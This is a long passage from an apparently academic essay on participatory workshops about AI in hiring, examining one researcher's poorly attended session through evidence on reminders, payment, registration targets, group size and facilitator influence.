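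Munarini did control her own research, and within it the four participants were at least consulted. They could challenge her definition of equity and propose indicators. She decided what to keep, and they had no sure way to find out what she had kept.

Calling this participation-washing would be unfair, because there was no decision to disguise. It could become so later if a company adopts the eight indicators and advertises them as the choice of young people who face discrimination. Munarini's openness about the turnout makes that harder. A modest remedy would have been to find one recipient in advance, such as an auditor willing to write a page in response to the indicators. This would have taken little effort and given participants a reason to think that someone outside the workshop would consider their answers.

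### Whether influence brings people in

The critics' claim about turnout is harder to support than their claim about power. Jacquet's Belgian interviewees gave several reasons for declining to take part in a deliberative event, and doubt about its influence was only one. People who give that reason may really have declined because they were tired, and chosen an answer that sounds more respectable.

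Experiments on voting test this view more strictly, because researchers can change how much people think their vote matters. In *One in a Million*, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2020) showed Americans different polls before elections for state governor, some suggesting a close race and others a comfortable win. Those who saw a close poll came to think the race was closer, but were no more likely to vote. A much larger follow-up also found little effect. The comparison with workshops is imperfect, since one vote hardly ever decides even a close race, and many people vote from habit or duty. Promising ten participants that an official will answer them changes their influence far more than a close race changes a voter's. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people will come if their contribution matters more.

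Influence more clearly affects how people judge a process. Allan Lind and colleagues (1990) gave students a task with targets to meet. Some could comment before the experimenter set the targets, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the process fairest. Those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment did, so people value being heard for its own sake as well as for the influence it gives them.

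A government that asks citizens for recommendations and then rejects them can end up with less political support than if it had never asked. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) gave about 3,100 Belgians different accounts of how a decision was made. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, a citizens' panel increased political support if the government adopted its recommendations and reduced it if the government did not. The respondents had not been on the panel, and their reactions don't show who would accept the next invitation. But people who had been ignored themselves would probably not be keener to return.

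None of these studies compares attendance at similar workshops with and without a promise to act. A 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey cited by the University of Edinburgh found that 60 per cent of UK adults feel they lack meaningful input into government decisions on AI. That feeling could make people eager to accept an invitation or convince them that attending is pointless.

The timing of Munarini's no-shows also counts against the critics' explanation. People who thought the workshop pointless had no reason to register, and those who registered are unlikely to have learned anything new about its influence before the day. If lack of influence were the main problem, she should have had few registrations, and most registrants should have come. The critics can reply that registering takes little effort, so people don't consider whether the workshop is worth attending until it is time to leave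 the house. If so, lack of influence would make them more likely to skip it because of rain or a better offer.

### Learning as a reason to hold a workshop

A workshop that changes no policy may still be worth attending for what people learn. Birhane and colleagues list confidence, knowledge and new social ties among the benefits of participation, which they describe as real but gradual and hard to measure. They think a simple comparison of costs and benefits can make such work look wasteful because it measures these benefits poorly. The Citizens' Track likewise aims to help people understand AI well enough to make decisions about it locally, whatever happens at the UN.

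A job applicant who learns at a workshop that software may have rejected them could ask the employer whether it did, or request an adjustment next time. Participants may learn more about this in a group of four with plenty of time to talk than in a lecture hall with forty people.

Critics can fairly object that any organiser whose workshop produced no results could use this defence. An organiser who means it should advertise the session as a chance to learn, and ask participants before and after what they know and what they feel able to do. Munarini reports no such questions. But one of the four came back to help with the next session, so presumably the first didn't seem a waste of time to them.

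## What gets people to attend

People with good reason to attend a workshop can still forget the date or lack childcare. Munarini gives similarly practical explanations for her near-empty room. She could not send reminders or afford to pay participants, and the session was the only one in her series that was not part of a larger event. Community-based researchers would add that most of the registrants had probably never met her.

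Researchers have tested several of these explanations in randomised trials, for example by sending reminders to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Most of the trials took place in clinics or dealt with recruitment to medical research, so it is unclear how well their results apply to a free workshop on AI.

### Whether two out of ten is unusual

Some absence is normal at free events. *Event Data Lab Report #05*, published by the event software company PheedLoop, gives a median no-show rate of about 28 per cent for 389 free events. In the worst quarter of them, at least 47 per cent of registrants did not attend. The data come only from PheedLoop's customers, who probably run more conferences than evening workshops.

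Relationship workshops for couples in Florida are a closer comparison. Mathematica's *Text Message Reminders and Their Impact on Attendance*, by Patnaik, Gellar and colleagues, describes a trial with 1,700 couples, in which 58 per cent of the registered couples who got no reminder came to the first session. These workshops required more time than Munarini's, with four sessions of two and a half hours each, according to the trial's public registration, Mathematica's *Testing the Effectiveness of Behavioral Text Messages to Promote Attendance*.

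Two out of ten is well below both rates, but ten people is a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying attendance rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 6 to 51 per cent. The Florida rate of 58 per cent is just outside it. If each registrant had that chance of coming, two or fewer out of ten would come about one time in 60. At the 72 per cent rate typical of free events, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

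Bad luck could still explain the low turnout. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but heavy rain or a transport strike can keep most of a group at home. Munarini also wrote about this session because it went wrong, and organisers whose workshops go as expected have less reason to write about them. If fifty organisers each held a workshop with ten registrants, and each registrant had a 58 per cent chance of attending, there would be a better than even chance that at least one workshop drew two people or fewer.

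### Reminders

Clinics have long studied missed appointments because they waste staff time. *Using digital notifications to improve attendance in clinic* (Robotham, Satkunanathan and colleagues, 2016) combined 21 randomised trials with about 16,000 patients. Attendance was 67 per cent among patients who received a text message and 54 per cent among those who did not. In the trials that counted only no-shows (patients who neither came nor cancelled), texts reduced the rate from 21 to 15 per cent. Several messages worked better than one.

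Other reviewers found smaller gains. *The Impact of mHealth Interventions*, a review of earlier reviews, cites two estimates of the relative increase in attendance from texts, 10 and 6 per cent. If attendance started at 54 per cent, that would be a gain of only three to five percentage points. Hasvold and Wootton (2011), in *Use of telephone and SMS reminders to improve attendance at hospital appointments*, calculated that reminders cut missed appointments by about a third, and that calls from a person worked better than automated ones.

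Reminders do not work everywhere. *Behavioural economic interventions to reduce health care appointment non-attendance* (Werner, Alsuhaibani and colleagues, 2023) lists several trials with no clear effect. One took place at a Swiss clinic for patients aged 12 to 24, closer in age to Munarini's participants than most patients are. Patients missed 16.4 per cent of appointments with text reminders and 20.0 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

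A clinic appointment differs from a workshop because the patient expects to benefit personally and a doctor is waiting for that patient alone. People who miss appointments have often forgotten them, so a text reminder can help. A reminder does less for someone who remembers the workshop but no longer feels like going.

In a four-session program for couples in Florida, a plain text message with the date and time of the first session raised attendance by about seven percentage points. Two fancier versions, with motivational messages, pictures and testimonials from other couples, did less well. Reminders made no difference to attendance at later sessions, because most couples who came once also came to the other three.

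The lack of reminders therefore explains only a little of Munarini's low turnout. If a reminder raises attendance from 58 to 65 per cent of registrants, ten registrations bring an average of 6.5 people instead of 5.8. Even the 13-point gain at clinics would have brought only about one more person.

Two other trials involved people more like her participants. *Curbing Adult Student Attrition* (Chande, Luca and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial with 1,179 adults in free literacy and numeracy classes at two English colleges. Attendance started at about 70 per cent and fell to 57 per cent by the ninth week. Weekly texts with encouragement and planning tips raised attendance by about four percentage points. *Increasing Engagement & Employment Outcomes in Workforce Development Programs* (The People Lab, 2022) describes a trial with 5,537 jobseekers in Los Angeles, some of whom received texts for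 14 weeks about workshops and other services at the city's job centres. During those weeks, 45.9 per cent of those who got texts had some contact with a centre, compared with 44.5 per cent of the others. The People Lab presents this as a success, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

| Setting | What the texts were about | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Health appointments | an appointment the patient had booked | 13 |
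| Relationship workshops | a session the couple had registered for | about 7 |
| Free adult classes | a weekly class the learner had joined | about 4 |
| Job centres | events and services in general | 1.4 |

The gain is larger where people had a definite plan to be somewhere at a set time. Four such different settings can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a reminder only works on people who already mean to come. Munarini's registrants had a definite date, so the second row is probably the best guide.

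### Who sends the message

If relationships matter as much as community-based researchers think, a message from someone familiar should work better than one from a stranger. A trial with 1,224 jobseekers in Bedford, England, comes closest to testing this. The local job centre texted them invitations to recruitment events, which they were free to ignore. Attendance was 10.5 per cent with the standard invitation, 14.8 per cent when it included the jobseeker's first name, and 17.4 per cent when it also included their adviser's name. It rose to 26.8 per cent when the adviser also wrote "I've booked you a place" and wished them luck.

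Most of these jobseekers knew their adviser, so the result gives the relationship view some support. But adding the adviser's name alone raised attendance by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Telling jobseekers that somebody had booked them a place raised it more. Advisers could also cut a jobseeker's benefits if they saw too little evidence of a job search, a power Munarini did not have. An organiser could still use the idea of a booked place, for instance by having a youth worker at the association write to members who had registered to say that a place was being kept for them.

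Goldstein and Roman summarise two 2018 experiments that also tested personal contact, with volunteers for Sister District, a US political organisation. Among people who had signed up for an event, a call or text to confirm raised attendance by 51 per cent compared with an email alone, but Goldstein and Roman warn that the samples were too small for firm conclusions. In the published version, *If you text them, they will come*, Haenschen (2022) concludes that a call plus a text works best for people who have already signed up.

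A later trial by Sister District involved 293 people who had signed up for a fundraising event and would get automatic email and text reminders. Half of them also received a text from a volunteer on the morning of the event. About 56 per cent of each group attended. Once people have had one or two reminders, another may add little, even if a person writes it.

Hock, Anderson and Potoski (2013), in *Invitation Phone Calls Increase Attendance at Civic Meetings*, tested phone calls to randomly chosen stakeholders and found that the calls increased attendance. Civic meetings resemble an AI workshop more than clinic visits do, because people attend as citizens and lose nothing personally by staying away. But people affected by a local planning dispute already know they have something at stake, while a job applicant may not know that an AI system has ever assessed them.

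### Payment

Paying people could increase registration, attendance among those who register, or both. The broadest evidence on registration comes from *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, a Cochrane review by Parker, Mongelli and colleagues (2026) that covers 91 studies of ways to recruit people to medical trials. It suggests, with low certainty, that payment may raise recruitment by about five percentage points.

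There is strong evidence that telephoning people who have not answered a posted invitation helps. It raised recruitment from 6 to 12 per cent. The evidence is equally strong that a better leaflet hardly helps. In six studies, researchers rewrote their leaflets with help from the kind of people they wanted to recruit, and recruitment stayed at about 7 per cent. An organiser with limited time would probably recruit more people by telephoning them than by rewording the advertisement.

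A small payment can get more people to respond to an invitation without getting more to take part. *A 2x2 randomised factorial SWAT of the use of a pen* reports on posted invitations to a yoga trial for older people with several health conditions. Half of the 818 envelopes contained £5 in cash, which people could keep whatever they decided. The money raised the share who returned a form from 12.2 to 18.8 per cent. But 14 people who were sent the money joined the trial, compared with 12 who were not, which is no real difference. Registering for a free workshop, like returning the form, is an easy first step.

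The same pattern appears in parenting classes at US daycare centres. In one trial that began with 1,050 parents, an offer of payment did not raise enrolment overall. It encouraged some parents to enrol, often younger and poorer ones, but had no effect on their attendance. These classes are a better comparison than medical trials because people have to keep turning up to a group in the evening or after work. Parents also had a reason to come besides money. In another programme, which paid $15 a session, the wish to be a better parent mattered more to them than the payment.

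Payment might therefore change who signs up more than how many people come. Mongelli, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants*, describe the ethical concern that payments in medical research mainly attract people on low incomes, who would then bear an unfair share of the risks. A workshop carries little risk, and people on low incomes were among those Munarini wanted to hear from, so the same effect would be an advantage there. The evidence for this effect is thin, however. Only 16 of the 91 studies in the Cochrane review reported participants' education, and Mongelli and colleagues note that in many surveys about payment, members of the public answer questions about imaginary trials.

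Payment does not guarantee attendance. Some people missed the first day of the Snohomish County assembly even though the organisers paid participants. The assembly had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many more would have stayed away without payment.

Some event organisers instead charge a fee, hoping that people who have paid will attend. PheedLoop's median no-show rate for paid events is about 17 per cent, 11 points lower than for free ones. In its *Event Data Lab Report #06*, PheedLoop first attributed the gap to payment, then added a correction in September 2026 calling this partly wrong. It had compared different events, and people who pay for a trade conference may differ in many other ways from those who register for a free talk. It would also have been strange for Munarini to charge people she wanted to consult about unequal access to work. The report also found no sign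 that a longer registration form produces more committed attendees, so her five questions are unlikely to have helped.

### Childcare, travel and timing

People who don't attend something useful cite lack of time more often than lack of money. Chande and colleagues report a survey from 2000 on what kept British adults from improving their basic skills. Being too busy was the main barrier for 51 per cent, while 17 per cent couldn't get time off work and 13 per cent mentioned money. People also say they are too busy to be polite when something else mattered more to them, so the true share may be lower.

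Werner and colleagues name transport and childcare among the reasons for missed health appointments. But 56 of the 61 studies they reviewed tested reminders and only two tested money, so the review gives workshop organisers almost no evidence about the effect of providing a babysitter or a bus fare. Researchers probably know so much about text reminders because texts cost almost nothing and are easy to randomise.

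Practical barriers also affect registration and attendance differently. Someone who never has childcare on Thursdays won't register for a Thursday workshop, so a badly chosen time should mostly reduce registrations. No-shows are more likely to result from surprises, such as a sick child, an extra shift or a cancelled train. Organisers can ask the partner association when its members are free, and can allow for no-shows by accepting more registrations than there are places.

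In Munarini's case, three of the four participants arrived late, which is one hint that logistics played a part in the low turnout. If they had trouble with the time, the journey or the building, some of the absent registrants may have had the same trouble and given up. A plain message with the time and directions, like the one that did best in Florida, would have helped with that.

Meeting online means people don't have to travel. Kim and colleagues found projects that used online sessions and flexible hours to include more people. The Digital Empowerment Foundation's *PAIRS Preview*, an account of an event on participatory AI, warns that engagement can't be online only, because it would miss people who lack good access or digital skills, or who need an intermediary to take part. Munarini's registrants found the form through a website or social media, so few of them would have had that problem.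 But people who share a flat may not want to describe discrimination at work where others can hear them, and Munarini valued the session most for its open conversation.

### A larger event around the workshop

Munarini's first piece of advice to other researchers is to hold the workshop as part of a conference or similar event, as she did with her two better-attended sessions. The host provides a room and refreshments, and its audience has already registered and travelled, so participants give up only whatever else they might have done with those two hours.

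The 31 women at Davies's Women's Institute session in September 2026 were also there for their monthly meeting. They would have come for almost any speaker, so the turnout is weak evidence of how much they wanted to discuss AI.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the host. The Women's Institute members were between 40 and 80, knew one another and heard about AI in general, while Munarini's participants were young strangers discussing automated hiring. Her fourteen practitioners worked in the field. The eleven-person session is the closest match to the four-person one, since the organiser, topic and intended audience were the same. But a previous participant also helped her with the larger session, and may have brought friends or made the event sound more appealing. An organiser with several workshops to run could find out more by tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to hold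 it alone or inside another event.

Even if holding a workshop at another event raises turnout, the participants will come from that event's audience. At an AI conference, Munarini would have drawn students and professionals who already follow the subject. A careers fair would be a better source of job applicants, though it would miss those who have stopped going to careers fairs.

An audience recruited through a host organisation expects the kind of event that organisation usually runs. Women's Institute members expect a speaker, so Davies planned the hour partly as a talk. His opening exercise relied on pictures, but several participants turned out to be visually impaired, which he could have learned in advance from a registration form. Munarini used a registration form and collected plenty of information, but most of the people who filled it in didn't come.

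### How many registrations an organiser needs

Organisers can also accept that some people won't come and aim for more registrations. Suppose that a workshop needs at least eight people, enough for two groups of four, and that each of *n* registrants comes with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them come is

*C*(*n*, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*)

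where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Adding up the results for *k* from 0 to 7 gives the chance of too few people. The organiser then raises *n* until that chance falls to 10 per cent or less.

| Attendance rate | Where the rate comes from | Registrations needed | Average number who come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | typical free event | 14 | 10 |
| 65% | Florida workshops with a plain reminder | 16 | 10 |
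| 58% | Florida workshops without reminders | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | a cautious guess | 21 | 11 |
| 20% | Munarini's session | 57 | 11 |

Ten registrations were too few for this target at any of these rates. Even at a 72 per cent attendance rate, the chance that eight or more people come is only 44 per cent. Munarini's plan for several small groups was therefore at risk before the day began, and would have been even with reminders.

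The table also shows how a reminder reduces the number of registrants an organiser needs. In Florida, the organiser would need two fewer. If a reminder added the same seven points to an attendance rate of 20 per cent, the number needed would fall from 57 to 42, a much bigger reduction for someone who struggled to find ten.

Planning for the worst rate risks overcrowding. An organiser who collects 57 registrations and then gets the Florida rate has 33 people in a room meant for a dozen, with one facilitator and too little food. But with 21 registrations, the chance of reaching eight attendees is only about 4 per cent if the true rate is 20 per cent. Munarini's result is consistent with any rate from 6 to 51 per cent, so it is a poor basis for choosing between these plans. A sensible organiser would start from the 50 per cent row, record who comes, and adjust the number for the next session.

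Turnout is harder to predict when people register together. If registrants sign up in pairs of friends who either both attend or both stay at home, the organiser needs 24 registrations instead of 21 at a 50 per cent attendance rate, and 64 at a 20 per cent rate.

### Reminders for people who give no name

A rough calculation shows that Munarini's decision not to ask for contact details was more reasonable than the empty room suggests. If 58 per cent of registrants attend without reminders, ten anonymous registrants yield 5.8 participants on average. If reminders raise attendance to 65 per cent, about nine registrants yield the same number. Asking for an address therefore lowers turnout if it deters more than 11 per cent of people from registering, or about 19 per cent if reminders have the larger effect found at clinics. Nobody knows how many people the question would have deterred, but they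 would probably have been those most worried about surveillance, whom the organiser of a workshop on hiring software has particular reason to want.

Munarini suggests two ways to keep the anonymity and still reduce no-shows. One is a calendar file that people download when they register, so that their phone alerts them on the day. The organiser learns nothing about them, but also can't tell them if the room changes. The other is an anonymous RSVP, where registrants use their nickname to confirm that they are still coming. This would at least give warning of a bad turnout. Sister District reports that in the fundraising trial, people who confirmed were much more likely to attend than those who did not. Because the organiser has no addresses for registrants, the request to confirm would have to reach them another way, perhaps through a post on the association's Instagram page two days before.

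The association could also send the reminders itself, since it presumably has its members' contact details, and Munarini would never see those details. But registrants would then have to trust the association with knowing who had signed up, and the reminders wouldn't reach people who found the workshop on LinkedIn.

An optional address is probably the best compromise. The organiser collects it on a separate form, away from answers about disability or migration, and deletes it once absent registrants have had time to explain their absence. With only ten registrants, matching submission times could link addresses to answers, so neither form should record the time. People who leave no address can still take the calendar file. Payment raises a similar problem because a bank transfer requires a name, though cash or a voucher at the door does not unless the university's finance office requires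 a signature.

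## How facilitation changes what a small group says

Reminders and payment can bring more people to a workshop, but what they say there depends partly on the facilitator's choices, such as who sits with whom, which questions to ask and when to move on.

### Why researchers doubt that a facilitator can be neutral

Dahl and Svanæs call it a myth that facilitators take no side. Readers tend to believe it because facilitators help people reach agreement, and many published accounts encourage this belief by describing a workshop's method but not the person who used it. Light and Akama (2012) object to this omission in *The human touch*, which looks at two cases in which designers worked with communities on plans to limit the damage from disasters. Such meetings can be emotional, and the designers had to adjust their focus and manner from moment to moment. Another designer using the same method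 might have ended up with a different plan.

Yngve Dahl and Kshitij Sharma interviewed 14 experienced facilitators for a 2022 study and identified six roles, which *Designing a Communication Bridge between Communities* (2023) lists as trust builder, enabler, inquirer, direction setter, value provider and users' advocate. The inquirer challenges participants' assumptions with follow-up questions and invites them to voice conflicting values. These roles can conflict. A users' advocate is not neutral between users and managers, and a direction setter may end a conversation that an inquirer would continue.

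*Thinking Inside the Box* (2026) cites a study in which students new to running design sessions had trouble staying comfortable with silence, staying open to unexpected turns in the discussion, and calling on people to contribute. A facilitator who fills every silence takes time from someone who needs a moment to think. Dahl and Svanæs suggest that designers should learn from teachers and nurses, who have long studied videos of their own work in their training. They returned to the subject with Sharma in *Facilitation Skills in Participatory Design* (2025). Munarini had learned to facilitate mainly by taking part in other projects' workshops.

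### Three moments in health-care projects

The clearest of Dahl and Svanæs's three cases took only a few seconds. A younger female nurse and an older male physician were acting out a ward round, first as it was and then as they would like it to be. The nurse picked up a foam model of a tablet and explained that whatever she recorded on it would be available at the next meeting. The physician wanted to keep the paper chart because he thought it was best. When the facilitator asked them to choose, the physician said he preferred paper, the nurse said "Ok", and the facilitator settled on paper.

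Dahl and Svanæs did not notice how easily they had accepted the physician's authority until they studied the recording. Nobody had asked him for a proper reason. They had known about the hierarchy between physicians and nurses but had no plan for dealing with it. They now suggest that participants agree beforehand to give arguments when they disagree. This would have helped the nurse, who had already given one, but could work against people less used to arguing in public.

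In another workshop, seven people, two of them residents of a care centre, designed interactive technology to make the centre more sociable. The facilitators let everyone try a game projected on a wall, then handed out printed symbols, sticky notes and tape for building models. The residents asked questions and commented on other people's ideas, but the transcript contained no design suggestions from either. The facilitators had chosen simple materials so that everyone could join in, but a resident still had to imagine what the technology would do when somebody stepped on a piece of paper. The facilitators learned of the problem because they ended by asking each participant about the method. One resident explained that he had too little experience of digital technology to see what it could offer.

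Patients with a chronic lung disease spent ten weeks testing an app for reporting their symptoms every day to a municipal call centre. The facilitators had planned to interview patients and staff together afterwards, but could not find a time that suited both. Interviewing them separately unintentionally gave the patients influence. Patients complained that daily reports were stressful and unnecessary when they felt fine. Staff complained that gaps in the reports kept them from spotting a decline, and one asked how long a silent patient was "supposed to lie dead" before anyone acted. The municipality decided that each patient would agree with the centre how often to report.

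Dahl and Svanæs think that in a joint interview the staff might have given medical reasons for daily reports, and the patients might have conceded. The facilitators had not expected a conflict because earlier workshops with both groups had been friendly and constructive.

Dahl and Svanæs do not regard the three cases as "hard" evidence, because nobody can repeat the same workshop with a different facilitator. They also picked the moments that seemed most instructive, so the cases cannot show how often a facilitator's small decisions change a result. The cases do show that such decisions are easy to miss, even for two researchers who knew about the inequalities in the room.

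### Who influences whom in groups of five and ten

In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Everyone read about a student who had plagiarised his final-year thesis, then ranked the importance of 13 issues, such as the extent of the plagiarism and the quality of his earlier work. Each group discussed the case for about 20 minutes as if it were a university committee. Afterwards everyone ranked the issues again, this time based on what their group had said and agreed.

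The second ranking shows what each person thought the meeting had been about. Fay and colleagues compared it with the other members' rankings, allowing for how much the members had agreed before the meeting. They also counted how often each person spoke after each of the others.

| | Groups of five | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a turn | 16.8 words | 22.0 words |
| Turns that someone interrupted | 31% | 25% |
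| Three-turn sequences that returned to the first speaker | 42% (17% expected by chance) | 29% (12% expected by chance) |
| Whose view of the meeting members came to share | the people they had talked with most | the person who had talked most |

The most talkative person had no special influence in the groups of five, and members of the groups of ten were no more influenced by people they had talked with directly than by others.

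Fay and colleagues argue that this happens because people in a group of five mostly address one other person while the rest overhear, but people in a group of ten address the whole room. To test this, they played the recordings to 100 people who had not taken part. Those who heard a group of ten agreed more with one another about what had mattered than those who heard a group of five. They also tended to share the dominant speaker's view, whereas the dominant speaker did not sway those who heard a group of five.

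These groups had no facilitator or expert, so "dominant" meant only that a member was talkative. The students also had nothing at stake. A person can also accept someone's account of a meeting without being persuaded by that person's opinions.

### Who speaks, and what goes unsaid

Even in groups of five, some people speak much less than others. In experiments published in 2012, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker formed 94 five-person groups with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose a principle for sharing out money that its members would earn. Some groups decided by majority vote, and others had to agree unanimously. In most mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared in groups with a few women that had to agree unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

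The mix also changed what the groups talked about. Under majority rule, women in groups with many women said more about children, families and the poor. The men in these groups did too, and the groups chose more generous support for the poor. The same may not hold for migrants or disabled people in a workshop, but including one person from a group does not guarantee that the others will hear that group's concerns.

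Varied groups can also fail to use what their members know, as Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, over 80 per cent of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When each member had read only part of it, no more than about a quarter did, although the four together still had all the facts. Later experiments showed that groups spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows. An organiser who brings together four people with different experiences wants to hear what only one of them knows, but it may never come up in an ordinary conversation.

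### What this means for a group of four

Munarini and her four participants made a group of five, the same size as the small groups in Fay and colleagues' experiment. She describes an engaged conversation in which people could speak at length about their own lives. The experiment's results would suggest a lively exchange that no single participant dominated, but the students took shorter turns in groups of five than in larger groups.

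But the workshop she had planned also relied on small groups, which would have had three to five people each if all ten registrants had come. If each group had split the fifty-minute indicator exercise equally, each person would have had 10 to 17 minutes to speak. With four participants and a facilitator, an equal share was 10 minutes. The low turnout therefore gave nobody more time to talk during the main exercise. A bigger change was that Munarini could take part in the whole conversation instead of moving between tables.

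This gave her more influence, even if she was careful not to talk too much. The students in groups of five took their view of the meeting from the people they talked with, and a facilitator talks with everybody. Suppose that after a participant speaks, the facilitator speaks next with probability *p*, and that a participant always follows the facilitator. Her share of all turns is then

*p* / (1 + *p*)

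If *p* is one half, the facilitator takes only a third of the turns, but she speaks next after half of each participant's turns. Each of the other three participants speaks next after a sixth of them. Every participant therefore has three times as many exchanges with her as with anyone else in the group.

As far as her paper shows, Munarini was also the only person in the room with professional knowledge of AI, and the participants had just heard her introductory talk. She says the small session had the advantage of letting her explain concepts to people individually. It probably was an advantage, but it also meant that her explanations shaped more of the conversation.

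Politeness may have added to her influence. Dahl and Svanæs cite a project in which designers became close to people with dementia while developing technology to help them walk safely. Some participants were unwilling to criticise the designs, perhaps because they feared giving offence. They became much more critical once the designers stressed that these were only prototypes and played down how much work had gone into them. Munarini was testing a definition of equity that she had helped to write. If the four knew that, they may have held back criticism of it.

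She does not report the gender balance of the four participants, or any rule for deciding which indicators to keep. Without a rule, an idea can be dropped because one person objects and the facilitator moves on, as happened to the nurse's tablet. An organiser collecting indicators does not have to choose between them during the workshop, so every participant can be allowed to add one without the others' consent.

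### Records that would show what happened

If four people agree on a thoughtful list of indicators, the cause may be a good conversation or a persuasive facilitator. To tell which, researchers need to know what the participants thought before the workshop began. Munarini's registration form asked for a definition of equity, but two of the four participants had not registered. She could have asked everyone to write a definition on arrival, after her talk and at the end. Changes between the first two definitions would suggest that the talk influenced participants, and later changes would suggest that the discussion did, including her part in it.

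A full recording would show who first proposed each indicator and what was said just before. An indicator that followed another participant's story would be evidence for the value of the group, while one that followed a hint from Munarini would be partly hers. Munarini recorded only the final presentations, which contain the finished indicators but not the discussion that produced them. Similarly, a recording of the nurse and the physician presenting their result would have shown only that they agreed on a paper chart.

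Her notes cannot fully replace the missing recording. In Fay and colleagues' groups of five, people's view of the meeting depended on whom they had talked with, so her notes may favour the participants who talked with her most. An independent listener would have helped, but people who overheard groups of five agreed less about what had mattered than people who overheard groups of ten. It would have been simpler to ask the four participants to write down the main points before they left.

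Researchers who have kept the original material can at least check their impressions against it. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), several of the researchers had designed and run the workshop on future cities that they analysed, and they realised this might lead them to exaggerate the effect of the AI-generated images they had used. The lead researcher therefore searched the records for cases in which the images had made little difference. Munarini could do the same for the practitioners' session, but not for the young people's conversation.

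She had a good reason not to record personal stories of discrimination. But the indicator exercise was about an invented company, so she could have asked for consent to record only that part. A helper could also have tallied who spoke after whom, which would have shown how much of the conversation went through her without recording what anyone said.

### Running a small session

The equity exercise was supposed to start with five minutes of writing alone. Munarini seems to have dropped this when she turned the exercises into a single conversation, but it was worth keeping. In a 1958 experiment at Yale, Donald Taylor and colleagues found that four people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas as four people working together. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) traced much of this difference to waiting, since people can't share their ideas while someone else is talking.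 Writing first avoids the wait, records what each person thought before the discussion, and helps the facilitator find experiences that only one person has had.

The writing could even come before the introductory talk, so that the participants' first examples are their own. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study of workshops with professional caregivers, similarly recommends starting with situations from participants' own lives and letting them brainstorm before the facilitator steps in.

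Going round the table gives quieter people a chance to speak. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five and found that groups performed worse on a range of tasks when a few members did most of the talking. This was a correlation, so making people take turns may not improve a group. Strict turns also make people wait, which Diehl and Stroebe warned about, but waiting does less harm if people have already written down what they want to say. The facilitator can wait to speak until everyone else has.

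Keeping practitioners and affected people apart at first also makes sense. *Ohhh, He's the Boss!* (2025) reports on workshops that brought together developers, designers and ordinary users of open-source software. In one workshop, a developer had more power over the group's final pitch than a user who lacked development skills and access to the editing software. The members of one three-person group eventually worked separately, each with their preferred tools, so that everyone could propose a design.

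Munarini's separate sessions avoided this problem, but the young people and the practitioners could not question each other, and she had to decide how their views fitted together. Dahl and Svanæs advise against using only separate groups, because people from different groups can solve problems together once the facilitator knows where they disagree. A joint session could have started from the young people's indicators, with the practitioners explaining which ones an employer could follow and the young people replying.

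Munarini had to change her plan while she waited for people to arrive. An organiser who expects absences can decide in advance what to do with each number:

| People who come | Plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | an interview that starts from examples the person has written down |
| 2–3 | writing alone, then one conversation in which the facilitator asks questions but suggests no indicators |
| 4–5 | writing alone, then a discussion that the facilitator joins only halfway through |
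| 6–10 | writing alone, then two groups of three to five, with the facilitator moving between them |
| 11 or more | writing alone, then groups of three to five, with a helper to take notes and answer questions |

The limit of five is cautious, because Fay and colleagues tested no sizes between five and ten. Groups of six or seven, which Munarini's plan allowed, might work just as well. A group without a facilitator may drift off topic or let one person take over, so the facilitator should stay within earshot. Having participants write individually also helps when people arrive over forty minutes, because those on time can begin and latecomers can join without interrupting anyone.

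## Whether participants can take over the facilitator's role

During the four-person session, Munarini invited participants to tell her if they wanted to work with her again. One of them later volunteered to help run the third workshop. Munarini thinks this made the workshop more inclusive, because the volunteer already knew the activities.

She calls the move from participant to co-facilitator a "redistribution of epistemic authority" and suggests that Harding and Collins might do the same. Epistemic authority is the standing to have what you say accepted as knowledge and to judge the worth of what others say. In a workshop, the researcher usually has this authority: she chooses the question, decides which remarks are findings and which are anecdotes, and writes the paper.

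Helping with a session need not change any of that. A researcher can hand over four different things, and can hand over one without the others:

| | What Munarini reports | What a full handover would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the activities | one participant helped run the third workshop | participants run a session without her |
| Setting the question | no change | participants choose the topic, which might not be hiring |
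| Holding the data and money | no change, and there was hardly any money | the youth association keeps the notes and the budget |
| Deciding whether to go on | no change | participants can hold a fourth workshop or decide against one |

The paper therefore documents only part of the first. Munarini doesn't describe which activities the co-facilitator led or what changed as a result. She counts the episode among "measurable redistributions of epistemic authority", but she measured only that one person took on a new role. Harding's theory sets a higher standard, which depends on whose lives the research questions come from. The co-facilitator may have had the experience Munarini was looking for, but the workshop still started from Munarini's question and her definition of equity. The Norwegian metalworkers had more authority in the 1970s, when they picked the problems themselves.

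### What lasted when researchers stepped back

Researchers seldom find out what happens to a project after they hand it over. In *Leaving the Wild*, Taylor, Cheverst and colleagues (2013) went back to two such projects. These appear to be a photo display in the English village of Wray and a public voting device that Taylor, Marshall and colleagues had helped to build for a disadvantaged community (*Viewpoint*).

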